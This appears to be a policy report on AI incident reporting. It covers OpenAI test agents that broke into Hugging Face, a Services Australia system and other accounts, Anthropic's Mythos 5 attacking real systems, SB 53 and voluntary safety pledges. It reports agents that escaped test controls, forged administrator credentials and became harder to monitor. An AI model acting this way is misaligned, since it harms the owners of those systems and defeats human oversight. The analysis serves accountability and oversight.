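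The notice to Services Australia was also easy to miss. OpenAI sent an email about a "security vulnerability" to an address the public uses to report possible flaws. It arrived at 2.42 am on 10 September, and staff first saw it almost 36 hours later, in a daily check of the inbox. Australia's Prime Minister, Anthony Albanese, complained about both the delay and the way OpenAI had delivered the message (*Press conference*, 2026). The email explained what the model had reached and offered a briefing, so OpenAI was not hiding the breach, but a phone call to the agency's security chief would have been faster.

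The next delay was inside the government. Services Australia confirmed the flaw on 15 September and reported it to the national cyber security centre that day, but the prime minister's office was not told until nine days after OpenAI's email. Officials were not confident they understood what the agent had done until OpenAI briefed them on 22 September. The public announcement came 97 days after the breach. OpenAI took up to 54 of those days to find the breach and at least 29 to report it, and the government took the last 14. A law that only set a deadline for the company to give notice would have left most of the first delay and all of the last one in place.

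### Publishing, correcting and sharing

The tabled documents show that Australian government staff worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before they were ready. Their worry was reasonable, since an early announcement can reveal an unrepaired flaw. But if a company and a government each wait for the other, the public may not learn of a breach for a long time. An agreed publication date would help, with a short extension if repairs are unfinished.

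Early reports of an incident are often incomplete. OpenAI (2026) called its 21 July findings on Hugging Face preliminary. Three days later, *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (Forlini, 2026) described growing calls for a fuller report. On 28 July OpenAI added that the models had also got into four accounts on four other services. Its August report disclosed the warnings from May and June, which its first report had not mentioned. Two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, published their own investigation of the models' behaviour the same day.

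Anthropic had to revise its explanation of why some of its models had gained access to real systems during tests. When it announced the incidents on 30 July, it said that a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). Readers would have blamed the set-up. In September Anthropic described a further experiment, in which it changed the record of one incident to make it clearer that Mythos 5 was not in a simulation. The model still attacked, even though it acknowledged a greater chance of real harm. Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, but the experiment showed that fixing the connection would not correct the model's behaviour. Regulators should be careful about punishing honest corrections like this one, because companies would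 respond by publishing later and explaining less.

OpenAI's disclosure may also have helped other developers find their own problems. Anthropic and Meta announced similar incidents in the weeks that followed. If OpenAI had warned them when its staff first noticed the agents' behaviour in late May, they could have checked their test environments about eight weeks earlier. But a channel for warnings between companies would not have been enough, because the warning had not reached the right people inside OpenAI.

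### California's 15-day rule

SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, requires frontier developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. According to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), the state said that the Hugging Face breach fell below the reporting threshold. The breach still looks like the sort of event that such a law would cover.

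The reason lies in the definition, which has four clauses. An incident has to meet only one of them.

| What the clause covers | The Hugging Face breach |
|---|---|
| Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or alters or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury | Nobody was hurt |
| Harm results when a catastrophic risk comes true | The reported damage was nowhere near this scale |
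| Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury | OpenAI arguably lost control, but nobody was hurt |
| A model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Open to argument |

Under the law, a risk is catastrophic only if a single incident threatens to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or to cause more than $1 billion in property damage, and the model contributes in one of several listed ways. These include carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and evading its developer's control. The models did something close to both at Hugging Face, but the second clause doesn't apply without damage on that scale.

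The fourth clause is the only one that requires no injury or damage, so it offers the best argument for a duty to report. The agents got around OpenAI's controls, but it is less clear that they used "deceptive techniques". Breaking through a barrier is different from misleading the people who built it, although some agents did forge administrator credentials. The clause also excludes behaviour in a test designed to produce it. OpenAI's test was designed to produce hacking, but not hacking of OpenAI, so the exclusion probably doesn't rule out a duty to report. Finally, the clause requires a materially increased catastrophic risk. OpenAI called the breach a "warning shot" and wrote that models were reaching a level that could allow "real loss of control", which supports a finding of increased risk. But the agents were only trying to get the answers to a test, so a company or an official could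 reasonably conclude that the breach did not materially increase the risk of a catastrophe.

If thieves stole the weights of a model that could help design a weapon, the definition's first clause would not require a report until someone was hurt. The 24-hour rule has the same weakness because it applies only to events that are already critical safety incidents, so under the first and third clauses the urgent warning comes after the first injury.

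Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, had earlier written a broader bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. Wiener told Mission Local that choosing the narrower law had been a mistake. SB 1047 would have given developers 72 hours to report an incident that demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm, such as a model acting on its own in a way no user had requested, even if nobody was injured. The Hugging Face breach would have been much more likely to meet that test than the one in SB 53.

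A lower threshold would still have helped Australia little. Developers have 15 days from discovery to report, so OpenAI would have had until 27 August to report the incident it recorded on 12 August. That is two weeks before it emailed Services Australia, but the report would have gone to an office in California. SB 53 does not require the developer or the state to tell the organisation whose system the model entered. The law also exempts incident reports from public records requests. From 2027 the office will publish an annual summary of the reports, combined and anonymised.

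### Confidential reports and public ones

Aviation is the usual model for confidential reporting. In December 1974 a TWA airliner descended too early on its way to Dulles airport, near Washington, and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had misread the same approach and narrowly missed the ground. United had warned its own pilots, but no system existed to pass the warning to other airlines.

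The Aviation Safety Reporting System, which began in 1976, collects reports of mistakes and close calls from pilots, controllers and mechanics. NASA runs it for the Federal Aviation Administration, the industry's regulator, so the reports do not go straight to the body that can punish the people who write them. NASA removes names and other identifying details, sends out alerts about hazards and puts the reports in a public database. If someone breaks a rule unintentionally and files a report within ten days, the regulator will usually waive the fine or licence suspension. This protection does not cover crimes or accidents. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents separately and publishes findings that name the airline.

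Aviation therefore uses two kinds of reporting, which serve different people.

| | Confidential, no-blame reporting | Public reporting |
|---|---|---|
| What it reveals | Close calls, confusion and small mistakes that people would otherwise keep quiet | Which company was involved, what happened and whom it affected |
| Whom it protects directly | The person who reports | People harmed, and customers choosing a product |
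| Main weakness | Outsiders can't compare companies or hold one responsible | Fear of blame makes reports fewer and more guarded |

A confidential reporting system for AI incidents might get a frank account from the staff member who let a test continue after an alert. A public report, which lawyers will have read first, is less likely to explain what that person saw and why it seemed harmless. Confidential reporting would not replace telling Services Australia or the Philadelphia police, who needed to know what had happened on their own systems.

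Anonymity would be harder to provide in AI than in aviation. Any of thousands of pilots could have misread an approach to an airport, but only a handful of companies run frontier models in large test environments. Removing the company's name from a report about agents that built a shared message board would not have hidden its identity from most people in the industry. To keep reports anonymous, the body that collects them would have to leave out more detail, combine several cases or wait before circulating them, all of which would make the warnings less useful.

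*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024), by Joe O'Brien and co-authors, proposes a confidential channel for reporting dangerous AI capabilities, modelled partly on how security researchers report software flaws. A central coordinator would receive evidence from developers and others, then pass the important reports to the government agencies and companies best placed to respond. The proposal is mainly about capabilities, but the same channel could carry warnings about incidents. A neutral coordinator could remove commercial details before other developers saw a report. Ding's model of warnings predicts less racing when a confidential route to defenders exists, which is another reason to build the channel. A company might use the channel as an excuse to tell nobody else, so the coordinator could set a publication date when it accepts a report.

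### Counting near misses

A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but didn't. Near misses are more common than disasters, so they can reveal a weakness before a disaster does. But counts of them are easy to misread. The Aviation Safety Reporting System warns against using its totals to measure how often something happens, because people choose what to report.

To compare incident counts, companies would first have to agree on what counts as one incident. OpenAI's agents entered Hugging Face, parts of OpenAI's own network, several outside accounts and an application belonging to a customer of another company. One developer might record this as a single incident and another as half a dozen. OpenAI's 19 published cases therefore can't show whether its models behave worse than those of a company that has published five.

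The count also needs a measure of activity. A hypothetical developer with 20 near misses in 2 million agent runs with internet access has a rate of 10 per million. Another with five in 100,000 such runs has a much lower total but a rate of 50 per million.

As with threat reports, readers need to know how much a company's monitors miss. The company could plant artificial incidents in its logs and see how many the monitors find. If they find 40 of 50 planted incidents, or 80%, and also find 24 real ones, the true number of real incidents is probably about 30. Real incidents may well be harder to spot than planted ones, in which case this estimate would be too low.

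### Calls for compulsory reporting

The UK has no general duty on AI developers to report incidents. Shaffer Shane argued for one in *AI incident reporting* (2024), a paper from the British think tank the Centre for Long-Term Resilience. By then, news outlets had recorded over 10,000 safety incidents in deployed AI systems since 2014, but no authority collected and investigated them as authorities do in aviation and medicine. In February 2026 the opposition's technology spokesman, Ben Spencer, proposed adding new kinds of AI failure to the incident-reporting clause of a cyber security bill. His amendment, quoted in TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 15* (2026), included near misses, meaning failures whose impact someone had "mitigated or prevented".

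The Hugging Face breach made the subject more urgent. In a letter dated 4 September, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), Chi Onwurah, chair of the House of Commons science committee, asked the minister for AI what reporting requirements covered such incidents and whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient. In November, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed the absence of mandatory incident reporting among ten critical gaps in the UK's framework for AI safety. The committee praised the UK's AI Security Institute but pointed out that it is not a regulator, and that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that companies will disclose incidents. The Australian case supports this view, because OpenAI cooperated once it had made contact but had no AI-specific duty to make contact by a set date.

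A law that required companies to report every alert would overwhelm officials with trivial reports. Suppose a developer runs a million agent tasks, ten of which involve a serious incident. If its monitor catches nine of the ten but also raises a false alarm on one in every thousand harmless tasks, it will produce about 1,000 false alarms for nine real incidents. A better law would require prompt reports only of confirmed events, such as a model entering someone else's system without permission, and would let companies report near misses as regular totals. It would also need a time limit for confirming events, or a company could avoid reporting by never finishing its investigation.

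Compulsory reporting would also cost money, because searching billions of runs takes staff and computing power. OpenAI can afford these more easily than a small developer can, so legislators could limit the duty to search to the largest developers and require everyone else to report only what they find. The government would have to spend money too. Services Australia needed five days to confirm the flaw after OpenAI's email arrived, so an incident office would need technical staff on call at weekends. Britain's committee similarly wrote that the government cannot manage AI safety without the right skills.

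The objection about legal exposure is harder to answer, because recent investigations might lead lawyers to advise companies to write down as little as possible about future incidents. The Alabama attorney general's office subpoenaed OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach in the same week that the company published its technical report, and other states asked it to preserve documents. California's attorney general is also investigating the company. Australia's taskforce is considering whether the Medicare breach was a crime.

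Complete immunity for companies that report incidents would be too generous, because it would let them escape responsibility for serious harm. US aviation law gives narrower protection. It bars the use of the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages, but injured passengers can still sue and prove their case from other evidence. An AI law could protect incident reports in the same way, but only for companies that report on time. Under such a law, OpenAI would have had a legal reason to send its email to Services Australia in August rather than September.

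## Voluntary pledges and reporting schemes

Before any law required AI companies to report incidents, governments asked them to make public promises about safety and openness. The best-known schemes are the White House commitments of 2023, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments made in Seoul in 2024, and the G7's Hiroshima reporting framework, launched in 2025. None of them includes a penalty for companies that break their promises.

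### How a pledge can work without a penalty

A company that publicly breaks a promise may lose customers, staff or investors. Competitors can also push one another to do better. Anthropic (2026) later explained that it had hoped its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, would start a "race to the top" in which other developers adopted similar rules. It also expected the policy to work inside the company, by making safeguards a condition of launching a model. An engineer who needs another month to finish a filter can make a stronger case for the delay if the company has publicly promised the filter.

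Signing a government pledge may also give a company a chance to be heard when officials write policy, and it lets the company prepare early for rules it expects anyway. The White House commitments were to last until regulations on the same subjects took effect. Some companies may hope that a successful pledge will persuade legislators that no law is needed.

Most of these pressures depend on somebody noticing a broken promise. If exposure is unlikely, a company may be better off breaking its promise, just as it may be better off ignoring a disclosure law with small fines.

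### The White House commitments

Seven companies signed the White House commitments in July 2023, eight more signed that September, and Apple signed in July 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the commitments' own wording. For example, the promise to reward outsiders for reporting flaws became two indicators: whether the company offers such rewards for its AI systems, and whether its existing programme for security flaws covers AI.

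Two researchers independently scored all 16 companies, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. They agreed in 76% of cases, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%.

| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Marking AI-generated audio and images | 92% |
| Reporting publicly on models | 64% |
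| Researching risks to society | 55% |
| Sharing information with companies and governments | 53% |
| Red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) | 35% |
| Helping with society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Protecting model weights | 17% |

(The paper also gives 23% for protecting weights. The difference comes from Palantir, which has full marks in the detailed scores and zero in the text.)

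The 92% at the top of the table is inflated because companies that make no audio or images got those points automatically. The eight companies that do make them averaged 84%.

A zero means that Wang and colleagues found no public evidence that a company had kept part of its promise. It doesn't mean the company broke the promise. Only one of the eight commitments, the one on public reporting, required companies to publish anything. A company could have guarded its weights extremely well, kept the details secret for good reason and still scored zero for protecting them. Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI nevertheless published enough to earn two of the three points.

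A zero for rewards is more damaging, because a reward can attract reports only if outsiders know about it. Eight companies scored zero on that commitment. If researchers searching for a company's programme couldn't find it, people with a flaw to report probably couldn't either.

A point doesn't prove much on its own. Meta earned one for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The commitment doesn't specify how companies should protect children, so Wang and colleagues gave credit for helpful steps even when a company's other actions worked against them.

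The scores also can't show that signing changed what companies did. All 16 companies earned the point for describing their models' abilities, which they would have done anyway to sell the models. The first seven signers averaged 69%, and the September group averaged 45%. Both groups had more than 15 months to publish evidence, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's existing practices fitted the commitments better. The July version of the commitments also covered only models more powerful than any then on the market, so a signer that never built one had promised very little.

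Some companies say they have kept their promises. Salesforce cited its rewards for finding security flaws but didn't say whether the programme covered its AI systems. Anthropic did better by publishing a web page that lists each of its commitments beside what it has done about them. Wang and colleagues recommend requiring signers to publish something similar, perhaps six months after signing. They also want future pledges to define success and to match each company's role, since a promise to protect model weights makes little sense for a company that hardly develops models.

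### The Seoul commitments

In May 2024, 16 companies from North America, Europe, Asia and the Middle East signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. They promised to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Tech Monitor reported that they also promised to end work on AI products whose risks they could not mitigate. Four more companies joined later.

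Anyone can check whether a company has published a document, so this promise is much easier to assess than most of the White House ones. The table combines METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which tracks the signers, with the dates of the frameworks.

| Published | Companies |
|---|---|
| By May 2024 | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI |
| June 2024 to December 2025, mostly in February 2025 | Amazon, Cohere, G42, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, xAI |
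| A narrower document only | IBM, Samsung |
| No framework | 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI |

Twelve of the 20 signers, including ten of the original 16, have published a framework for severe risks. The three best-known frameworks already existed when the companies met in Seoul, so the summit helped spread an existing practice.

The Future of Life Institute still found no framework from Mistral or Zhipu, now called Z.ai, in evidence gathered up to June 2026. In a statement to Axios, quoted in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, Mistral objected to its low grade, arguing that the institute's index penalises open models, whose users can add the safety controls they need. That may be a fair complaint about the grade, but it doesn't explain why Mistral hasn't published the framework it promised in 2024. The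 company has kept its access to governments despite the omission. France invited its executives to a working lunch with G7 leaders in June 2026, along with those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*.

The published frameworks vary widely in strength. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored all 12 against 65 criteria drawn mostly from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest (34%) and Cohere lowest (8%), and the median was 18%. Low scores are unsurprising, since those industries have had decades to develop their methods. A more useful benchmark is a framework that combines the best commitment AI companies have already made on each criterion, which would score 54%, three times the median.

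Vague wording is the more serious problem for anyone trying to hold a company to its promise. Most of the frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important steps, including pausing development. A company that has promised only that it may consider a pause can't break that promise. Every company also scored below 25% for defining how much risk it would accept. If a company doesn't define that limit, readers can't tell whether it has taken more risk than it meant to allow.

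### The Hiroshima reporting framework

The G7 countries began the Hiroshima AI Process in May 2023 and later that year adopted a voluntary code of conduct with 11 recommended actions for developers. In February 2025 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, launched a questionnaire about how organisations follow the code. Its 39 questions, in seven sections, cover subjects such as finding and managing risks, internal responsibility for AI, labelling AI-generated content and safety research. Each organisation writes its own answers, and the OECD publishes them.

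The first cycle produced reports from 20 organisations in seven countries, according to the OECD's *From "black box AI" to operational AI transparency*. *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), a Brookings Institution assessment, found that the total had reached 24 by late November 2025, including nine from Japan and seven from the United States. BriefGlance's *OpenText Joins OECD's Global AI Reporting Framework* reported that the software company OpenText joined in May 2026, which would make at least 25. This is a small share of the organisations that could take part. Even among the 17 on the task force for developing the questionnaire, fewer than half had answered it.

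Bogen and colleagues found that answering the questions helped organisations decide who was responsible for what, find gaps in their policies and bring scattered documents together. A business choosing a supplier can also learn from the answers how each one organises its risk management, which a system card for a single model seldom covers in full.

The reports are hard to compare, because the questionnaire leaves so much to the respondent. They range from nine to 60 pages. Thirteen organisations described practices across the whole company, ten mixed these with details of particular models, and one concentrated on its models. If one supplier writes that it tests "our systems" for security flaws and another describes its tests of a single product, a customer can't tell which tests more thoroughly.

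The reports are also hard to verify. The OECD collects, publishes and analyses them, but the scheme doesn't include an audit of the answers. Bogen and colleagues found that most organisations didn't clearly separate what they already did from what they planned to do, and that few gave figures such as error rates. This is partly because many questions ask only whether an organisation does something. Some large developers mainly referred readers to their existing policies and system cards, and these linked pages can change after the report is published.

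Flexibility has advantages. Three of the first 24 respondents had fewer than ten employees and might not have managed a stricter form. The OECD article also argues that voluntary schemes can adapt to new technology more easily than laws. But its comparison of the Hiroshima reports to large banks' standard risk disclosures goes too far, because banks have to make those disclosures and regulators can examine them.

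On 28 May 2026 the OECD (2026) launched version 2.0, with a focus on small and medium-sized companies. That will probably attract more participants, but more reports won't make any of them easier to trust. Bogen and colleagues had recommended that organisations disclose which parts of their answers an independent auditor had checked, who the auditor was and what the auditor found. They also suggested that governments consider the reports when awarding contracts, which would give companies a stronger reason to take part. The G7's digital ministers welcomed the new version, according to Digital Watch's *G7 digital and technology ministers agree on priorities on AI*, but the texts their leaders adopted in June did not mention the process.

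### How companies weakened their promises to pause

The most demanding promise in a safety framework is to stop developing or releasing a model when its safeguards are inadequate. In December 2025, METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found conditions for halting deployment in nine of the 12 frameworks and for halting development in eight. By summer 2026, the Future of Life Institute had concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned their pledges to pause unilaterally.

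OpenAI had added an exception in April 2025. It wrote that "we may adjust our requirements" if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment, and check that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Fortune (2025) reported that critics objected to the exception. The conditions are sensible, and the announcement would at least alert the public, but OpenAI itself decides whether it has met the conditions.

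Anthropic made a larger change on 24 February 2026, when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy. In earlier versions, it had promised not to train or deploy models that could cause a catastrophe unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, points out that this promise always had an exception. In 2023, the exception covered only an extreme emergency, such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, in 2024, extended it to cases where a competitor was about to pass one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards. The 2026 rewrite removed the general promise and turned some of the stricter safeguards into recommendations for the whole industry.

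Anthropic mainly argues that one company can't keep the world safe by stopping alone. If it paused while less careful developers continued, they would set the pace and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research on the best models. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) concedes that this situation "has not yet arisen". The company also found its thresholds harder to apply than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing didn't show that the risk was high either. Longer laboratory studies gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models were available by the time they finished. Some of the strictest safeguards may also be beyond any single company. Anthropic cites a RAND report that calls the highest level of protection against theft by states "currently not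 possible".

Williams and Freund report another argument for the change, which is that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, since an admission could have forced it to stop. The same problem makes companies reluctant to run tests when bad results have serious consequences for them.

Anthropic's current policy still promises to delay "highly capable" models in some circumstances. These are models that could replace or dramatically speed up large teams of top researchers in sensitive fields.

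| Situation | Anthropic's promise |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has such a model, and clearly no competitor will have one soon | Delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead |
| All competitors with such models have strong safety measures | Delay until it matches or exceeds them |
| Any competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |
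| A close competitor lacks strong safety measures | No promise to delay, though it would "strongly consider" a pause |

The last row follows from the first two, and it may be the most likely situation in a close race. One careless competitor is enough to release Anthropic from its promise. The second row also requires strong evidence about competitors' safety measures, which Anthropic admits it will often lack. Such a conditional pledge therefore depends on how much other companies disclose. If two careful developers each promise to match the other's safeguards but keep their own secret, neither promise will take effect.

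Less is public about the reasoning at the other two companies. Meta said in its framework, quoted in METR's 2025 survey, that it would "stop development" of a model with critical risks it couldn't mitigate, so its retreat is presumably recent. Google DeepMind's chief executive has suggested that no single company can slow down without help from regulators, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

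The Future of Life Institute's reviewers called the changes a "moving goalpost". Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist on the panel, said that companies now plan to release systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". This overstates Anthropic's policy. The company kept its existing protections, including filters meant to block help with chemical and biological weapons, and it can still choose to pause. But Russell is right that the policy allows Anthropic to release a model whose risks the company itself considers too high, provided that it explains its decision.

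Williams and Freund were also critical at first but later became more favourable. They had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they prefer an honest statement of what it will do to a promise it wouldn't keep. In place of the old promise, Anthropic now publishes a list of safety goals and, every three to six months, a Risk Report, which covers internal models that pose significant additional risks. Williams and Freund still worry that other developers will copy the weaker promise without the extra disclosure. They also argue that a company that believes only collective action will work should campaign harder for regulation.

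The change damaged trust partly because people had thought the old promise was firmer than it was. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, acknowledged in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that it had been easy to get the impression that Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast". A company that benefits from such an impression for more than two years bears some responsibility for it, even if a footnote stated the exception from the start.

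In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed having the option to slow or pause frontier development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive said he would support a pause. The Future of Life Institute notes that every such proposal requires several leading companies, including ones in the United States and China, to stop at the same time under verifiable terms. None of the proposals defines what would start a pause, what would end it or who would decide.

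### What the pledges achieved

Voluntary frameworks gave the industry a common format. All 12 that METR examined describe safeguards for released models, accountability arrangements and an update process. Eleven cover the security of model weights, and nine define dangerous levels of ability. Regulators and researchers can look for the same parts in each document, even though the contents differ. California, New York and the EU later built requirements on these frameworks. Because companies had already written such documents, it was harder to argue that requiring them was impractical.

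Some promises also changed what companies did. Anthropic says its policy pushed it to build better filters to block help with biological and chemical weapons. It put the filters into use in May 2025 with a wider set of protections, and says some other companies have since introduced similar filters. This is Anthropic's own account, and the company might have built the filters without a pledge, but a published deadline or condition can plausibly help safety staff compete for time and money.

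Anthropic's larger hope was that its thresholds would alert the world to danger and lead other companies and governments to act. By its own assessment, this mostly failed. The pledges worked best where a company could keep them alone at a reasonable cost, such as by writing a framework or building a filter, and worst where keeping them might mean falling behind a competitor.

Outsiders could at least see which written pledges companies had withdrawn, because METR had quoted the old frameworks and Anthropic keeps a public log of changes to its policy. Stelling and colleagues found that some other revisions had weakened commitments without a clear justification, and that without a log, readers can't easily tell a sensible update from a retreat. Requiring companies to publish every old version, with a reason for each change, would burden them very little.

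## Laws that require disclosure

California's SB 53 makes some of these promises enforceable. The state can fine a large developer for breaking the safety framework that the developer wrote and published, though it sets no safety standard of its own. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the act in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. New York and Illinois have also passed similar laws. The European Union regulates many of the same companies, but its rules require them to disclose more to regulators and business customers than to the public.

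### Who owes what under SB 53

The act applies to frontier developers, defined as those that have trained, or begun to train, a foundation model using more than 10²⁶ calculations. Later fine-tuning counts towards the total, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws. A company that used 8 × 10²⁵ calculations in its first training run and 3 × 10²⁵ in fine-tuning would therefore be a frontier developer.

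Most of the duties fall on large developers. A frontier developer counts as large if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

| Subject | Every frontier developer | Large frontier developers only |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | No duty | Write, publish and follow one, and review it every year |
| New model | Publish basic facts, such as release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions | Also summarise the assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the part outside evaluators played |
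| Internal use | No duty to report risk assessments | Send the state a summary of risk assessments, normally every three months |
| Honesty | Make no materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk | Make none about following the framework either |
| Penalty | None in the act | Up to $1 million per violation |

The revenue test exempts small companies, but it also exempts well-funded ones that have little revenue yet. A new laboratory that had raised $5 billion from investors and trained an enormous model would have to publish the model's release date and languages, but no risk assessment. Outsiders can't easily tell who has crossed the computing threshold, because most developers don't disclose how much computing power they use. California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, whether to update these definitions. It must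 consider, among other things, whether outsiders could verify who meets them.

Deployers have no duties under the act. For example, it doesn't require a hospital to tell its patients or the state that it uses a frontier model to draft letters.

### From the framework to the release

A framework must describe how the company approaches ten subjects, including the thresholds at which a model's abilities become dangerous, the safeguards applied at those thresholds, the decision to release a model, the use of outside assessors, the security of model weights and the risks of using a model inside the company. The act doesn't prescribe any threshold or safeguard, so a company with a weak framework complies if the framework covers the ten subjects and the company follows it.

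Companies can also change their rules, and they have 30 days after a material change to publish the new version and a justification for it. A company could relax a rule, release a model the next day and explain the change four weeks later. The act doesn't specify which version governs a model released between the change and its publication.

A company must publish a transparency report, which can be a system card, by the day it releases a new model. A delay like Google's three weeks in 2025 would now probably break the law if the model was above the computing threshold. But the company's own framework determines how much a model must change before it needs a new report, so a dispute over whether an update is "new" starts from the company's definition. Purely internal use doesn't count as deployment, so Anthropic would not have had to publish a report during the six weeks or more that it used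 Mythos Preview internally. Those six weeks could also fall between two of the quarterly summaries that companies send to California's Office of Emergency Services. Only staff who need to know may see the summaries, and the public can't obtain them through a records request.

The ban on false statements exempts those that a company made in good faith and that were reasonable at the time. The exemption covers a developer that honestly and reasonably misreads a test result, but not one that claims to have finished tests it skipped.

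A company may redact its published documents to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing the protected information, and keep the full text for five years. If a company blacked out the success rate in a test of knowledge about biological weapons, for example, readers would see that it had removed a test result for public safety reasons, and an investigator with a subpoena could still read the number four years later. But the act doesn't provide for anyone to review redactions when companies make them, and companies don't have to send the state the full text.

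A company can also easily avoid redacting anything. The act requires only summaries of risk assessments, so a company can leave out a detail without explaining the omission, provided that the summary isn't misleading.

### What the legislature removed

The July 2025 version of the bill would have required more than the enacted law. The table compares the two, using the description of the earlier version in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025).

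| Subject | July 2025 | Enacted law |
|---|---|---|
| Framework | Describe tests and safeguards "in specific detail" | Describe how the company "approaches" each subject |
| Risk from internal use | Publish the assessments | Send the state a confidential summary |
| Outside testers | Disclose how much access they had before release, and any limits on what they could say | Summarise the extent of their involvement |
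| Release of a model that poses a catastrophic risk | Publish the reasons for going ahead | No separate duty |
| Audits | Every year from 2030, as the committee proposed | None |

Each change left outsiders with less to check. Dropping the rule on testers' access may matter most in practice, because a company can say that an outside organisation tested its model whether the testers had two days with a restricted version or two months with full access. Two industry groups, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, opposed the bill in July, and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed it unless legislators amended it.

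### OpenAI and the missing risk tiers

The Midas Project, a non-profit watchdog, has twice accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53. The first accusation, in February 2026, concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI had rated "High" for cybersecurity risk. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework called for safeguards against deception and sabotage by such models, and the Midas Project saw no sign that OpenAI had put them in place. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reported OpenAI's reply that it needed the safeguards only if the cyber ability came "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. OpenAI believed the model lacked this autonomy but acknowledged that it had no definitive test for it. It also called the wording of its own framework "ambiguous".

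In May OpenAI published the Frontier Governance Framework to meet its legal duties. It covers four categories of risk: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. In September the Midas Project pointed out that the system cards for three later releases, the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra, assigned no risk tier in any category (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). OpenAI answered that it was "confident" in its compliance and that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach.

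OpenAI's promise was less definite than the accusation suggests. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* defines three tiers for each category except harmful manipulation, for which the company calls its approach "exploratory". OpenAI wrote that it estimates risks with these tiers "where appropriate and practicable". It promised to publish "details of these assessments" when it launches a model, but not the tiers themselves, so omitting a tier does not automatically break the promise.

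OpenAI's position is weaker on loss of control. It wrote, without qualification, that it currently estimates the severity and probability of harm from this risk, and that it reviews the tiers in each category before accepting the risk that remains. SB 53 separately requires it to publish a summary of the assessments it makes under its framework and their results. If OpenAI assessed Astra for loss of control, it should have published a summary, and if it made no such assessment, it appears to have departed from its framework. OpenAI could argue that the card's sections on monitoring and outside evaluations are the summary, since the act doesn't require a particular format, and a court might agree.

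Some of the missing tiers would also have been more informative than others. OpenAI had already rated Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, which suggests that Astra would be in the top cyber tier of the new framework. The Preparedness Framework has no equivalent rating for loss of control. In the new framework, a model at tier 2 for that risk can reliably evade several methods of detection, including monitors that read its reasoning. OpenAI had reported that Astra was substantially harder to monitor than its earlier models, and its agents had broken into Hugging Face two months before. Customers and officials had good reason to want to know whether Astra had reached tier 2.

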